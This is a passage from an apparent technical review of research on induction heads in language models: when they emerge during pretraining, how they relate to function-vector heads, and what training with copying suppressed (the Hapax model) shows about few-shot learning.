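### Batch size, context length and repetition

*Predicting the Emergence of Induction Heads in Language Model Pretraining* gives a formula for when the heads appear. It combines GPT-2-style models of 50 to 350 million parameters with six Pythia models of up to 6.9 billion. Emergence means the point where the highest prefix-matching score begins to climb. For 35 models, the best fit was

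$$U = \frac{e^{13.26}}{B^{0.37}\, C^{0.62}},$$

where $U$ is the number of training steps, $B$ the number of sequences per step and $C$ the number of tokens per sequence. Doubling the batch size brings the heads forward by 23% in steps but delays them by 55% in tokens, because each step uses twice as many. Doubling the context length means 35% fewer steps and 30% more tokens.

Model size had no significant effect. This agrees with Olsson and colleagues, who saw the phase change at a similar point in models of very different sizes.

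The predicted and observed numbers of tokens had a correlation of 0.986, but this overstates the formula's accuracy because both numbers include $B \times C$, which varied by a factor of several thousand between models. In most tests on models left out of the fit, the formula still explained 80–90% of the variation in steps.

For Pythia 1B, with 1,024 sequences of 2,048 tokens per step, the formula gives 0.8 billion tokens. This fits Xu's measurements, in which selectivity was still low at 1.1 billion tokens and high at 2.1 billion. For OLMo and OLMoE, which used about 2 and 4 million tokens per step, the formula gives roughly 0.6 to 1.3 billion for any context length between 2,048 and 8,192. By this estimate, both models started forming induction heads before their first released checkpoints.

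The formula does worse on attention-only models. It predicts 0.37 billion tokens for the original small models, whose phase change began at about 1 billion, and 0.15 billion for the Timaeus model, whose induction heads began to form at 0.87 billion. It leaves out the learning rate, the warm-up and the vocabulary size, all of which could matter. The effects of batch size and context length may therefore carry over to other models better than the formula's constant does.

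With batch size and context length fixed, more repeated token pairs in the text made the prefix-matching score climb faster but did not significantly change when the climb began. With too few repeated pairs, no induction heads formed.

No induction heads formed on natural text with contexts of 16 tokens or fewer either, at least within a billion training tokens. They formed in Lieberum's model with contexts of four tokens, presumably because the synthetic data contained enough repetition even at that length. This supports Lieberum's view that the minimum context length depends on the data.

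Whether induction heads form also depends on how reliably a pair repeats. In another 60 models, trained on artificial text with natural pair frequencies, the researchers varied how often an earlier A came up again and how often B then followed it. Induction heads formed when A recurred at 10% of positions and B followed 30% of the time, but not when A recurred at 30% of positions and B followed 10% of the time. In both cases, B completed a repeated pair at 3% of positions.

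Longer lists delayed the circuit's formation in Muşat and colleagues' task, but in natural text a longer context also contains more repeated pairs and gives the model more tokens to learn from at each step.

### Two meanings of in-context learning

The strongest original claim is that induction heads account for most in-context learning. Whether this is true depends on what "in-context learning" means. It can mean the fall in loss from earlier to later tokens in the context, which the in-context learning score measures, or few-shot learning from examples in the prompt.

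Olsson and colleagues measured in-context learning by how much a model's loss falls later in the context. They acknowledged that this doesn't isolate specific behaviours, but expected it to correlate with few-shot performance on average. For large models, they claimed only correlational evidence that induction heads drive in-context learning. Later researchers tested larger models and checked whether the loss measure tracks few-shot performance.

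### Function-vector heads

Yin and Steinhardt compared induction heads with function-vector heads in 12 models of 70 million to 7 billion parameters. Function-vector heads produce function vectors, which are summaries of a task. Adding a function vector to a model's activations can make the model perform the task even when the prompt has no useful examples.

To find these heads, the researchers shuffled the answers in a prompt, so that "hot" might be paired with "small" in a list of opposites. They then replaced one head's output with its average output on correct prompts for the same task. The head's score is the resulting gain in the probability of the right answer $y$:

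$$S_{\text{FV}} = p(y \mid \text{shuffled, head replaced}) - p(y \mid \text{shuffled}) .$$

If the probability of the right answer rises from 0.05 to 0.15, for example, the head scores 0.10.

Induction heads and function-vector heads are mostly separate. In seven of the 12 models, the top 2% of heads by induction score and the top 2% by function-vector score did not overlap, and in the other five the overlap was 5–15%. But the two scores are correlated. In most models, function-vector heads had higher induction scores than at least 90% of all heads.

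This correlation matters for ablation. Crosbie and Shutova found that removing induction heads hurts few-shot learning, and Yin and Steinhardt's first ablations showed the same. Yin and Steinhardt then removed only the induction heads that were not among the top function-vector heads, and separately removed only the function-vector heads that were not among the top induction heads. They tested 19 tasks, with ten examples in each prompt.

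In models with more than a billion parameters, removing the remaining function-vector heads hurt few-shot accuracy considerably, while removing the remaining induction heads hurt it about as little as removing random heads. The gap between function-vector and induction heads grew with model size, and in the smallest model removing either group had a similar effect.

On the in-context learning score, by contrast, removing induction heads had a larger effect than removing function-vector heads in models with more than 345 million parameters, although the difference shrank as models grew. In the smallest models, removing either kind had little more effect than removing random heads. So even on the original measure, these ablations don't establish that induction heads supply most of the benefit from context.

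Olsson and colleagues suggested that large models might use a looser form of induction, matching words by meaning as well as by identity. Yin and Steinhardt identified induction heads by their attention on repeated random tokens, so their ablations could have missed heads that match only by meaning. However, Olsson and colleagues had proposed that the same heads do both kinds of matching, and the few-shot results are evidence against that stronger claim.

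Function-vector heads also appeared much later in training than induction heads. In the Pythia models, induction heads emerged at about step 1,000 of 143,000 (roughly 2 billion tokens) and function-vector heads at about step 16,000 (roughly 34 billion tokens). Many function-vector heads had high induction scores early on, which fell as their function-vector scores rose, but Yin and Steinhardt never saw a function-vector head turn into an induction head.

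They suggest that learning induction may help a model learn the more complex function-vector mechanism. Alternatively, some heads might implement both mechanisms, with their induction scores falling as their attention spreads. They consider this less likely, because removing function-vector heads with low induction scores still reduced performance substantially.

### Training with copying suppressed

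The stepping-stone idea predicts that a model prevented from forming induction heads will have trouble with few-shot learning. *In-Context Learning Beyond Copying*, first released as "In-Context Learning Without Copying", tested something close to this. The researchers trained two models, each with a billion parameters, on the same 41.7 billion tokens. One, called Hapax, was not trained to predict any token that completed a pair already seen in the context. In *lamp, frog, salt, lamp, frog*, the second *frog* would not count towards the loss. This rule excluded 31.7% of tokens from the loss.

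The few-shot tests used 34 tasks that require more than copying from the prompt, such as naming a country's capital, with five examples each.

| | Standard | Hapax |
|---|---|---|
| Heads whose prefix-matching score ever exceeded 0.8 | 12 of 128 | 1 of 128 |
| Accuracy on repeated random tokens, step 5,000 | 93.7% | 13.3% |
| Few-shot accuracy, all 34 tasks | 20.6% | 19.5% |
| Same, with the right answer kept out of the examples | 15.1% | 22.1% |
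| Four grammar and word-meaning tasks | 30.3% | 39.8% |
| Eight translation tasks | 4.3% | 6.1% |

A control model that ignored the same number of tokens, chosen at random, still copied with 93.5% accuracy at step 5,000. Hapax therefore lost copying ability because of which tokens it ignored, not how many.

Few-shot accuracy was almost the same in the two models. Hapax did better when the answer was kept out of the examples, but that test favours a model that avoids repetition. In a sentiment task with two labels, every example then shows the wrong label, so a model that copies will fail. The grammar and translation tasks make a fairer comparison because their answers rarely appear in the examples, and Hapax did better there too. A pair of models with 2.8 billion parameters gave similar results (23.0% for the standard model and 25.2% for Hapax on all tasks).

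Hapax did much worse when the answer was in the prompt. It scored 19.1% on picking the first of three words, compared with 94.9% for the standard model. Induction, or something trained by the same signal, evidently still matters for few-shot tasks that involve copying.

The in-context learning score also depended on copying. In two additional runs, the standard model's score settled at 0.42 nats, close to the original 0.4, while Hapax's score stayed near zero and then went negative. This is expected because Hapax had no training on repeated pairs, which become more common later in a text.

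A more informative comparison used only positions where copying could not give the right token. At those positions, the standard model's score had no sudden jump, and the two models scored about the same. The jump in the original score therefore seems to come mainly from tokens that a model can copy. *Language Models "Grok" to Copy* (2024) also uses the score to check when copying has stopped improving, and attributes later drops in training loss mostly to other abilities.

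In the additional runs, both models stayed below 3% on the few-shot tasks until step 3,000 and then improved together. The correct answers did not appear in the examples for these tasks. The standard model's in-context learning score had already peaked at step 1,600. Function-vector heads also formed in Hapax, and its few-shot performance depended on them.

This is good evidence that few-shot learning does not need the abrupt phase change. It is weaker evidence that few-shot learning needs no induction at all, because Hapax still had about a third of the standard model's copying ability at the end of training. A stricter version, which also ignored pairs of similar tokens, lost 89% of that ability, and its few-shot accuracy fell to 10.9%. But this version ignored more than half of all tokens, many of them useful for other reasons, so the loss of copying may not explain the drop in accuracy.

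### From copying an example to combining several

Few-shot learning may also consist of several abilities that develop at different times. Yang, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *From Copying to Composition*, designed a task in which copying and combining information give different answers. A prompt might define the endings "-or" for *big*, "-um" for *one* and "-nak" for *many*, and show that one big "zud" is "zud-or-um". The model must then give the word for many big "wugs". Combining the definitions gives "wug-or-nak", while copying the endings of the closest example gives "wug-or-um".

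Of 17 models, six clearly preferred the copied answer and eight clearly preferred the correct one. Size did not explain the difference, since Pythia-12B preferred the copied answer while the much smaller Qwen3-1.7B preferred the correct one.

Yang and colleagues also followed OLMo-2-7B through training, blocking its attention to different parts of the prompt. Early on, the closest example had the most influence on the answer. Between 336 and 630 billion tokens, the requested value (here *many*) became more influential. Accuracy rose above chance only at about 1.5 trillion tokens, and the model began writing the correct form without a list of options at about 3.6 trillion. They did not measure when its induction heads formed, but Xu's three models all had induction heads by 23 billion tokens.

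In a smaller model, Yang and colleagues penalised ten heads that favoured the copied answer until those heads almost stopped attending to the copied ending. The model still never produced the correct form. It learned to do so only when its training included documents with definitions of endings followed by prompts for them.
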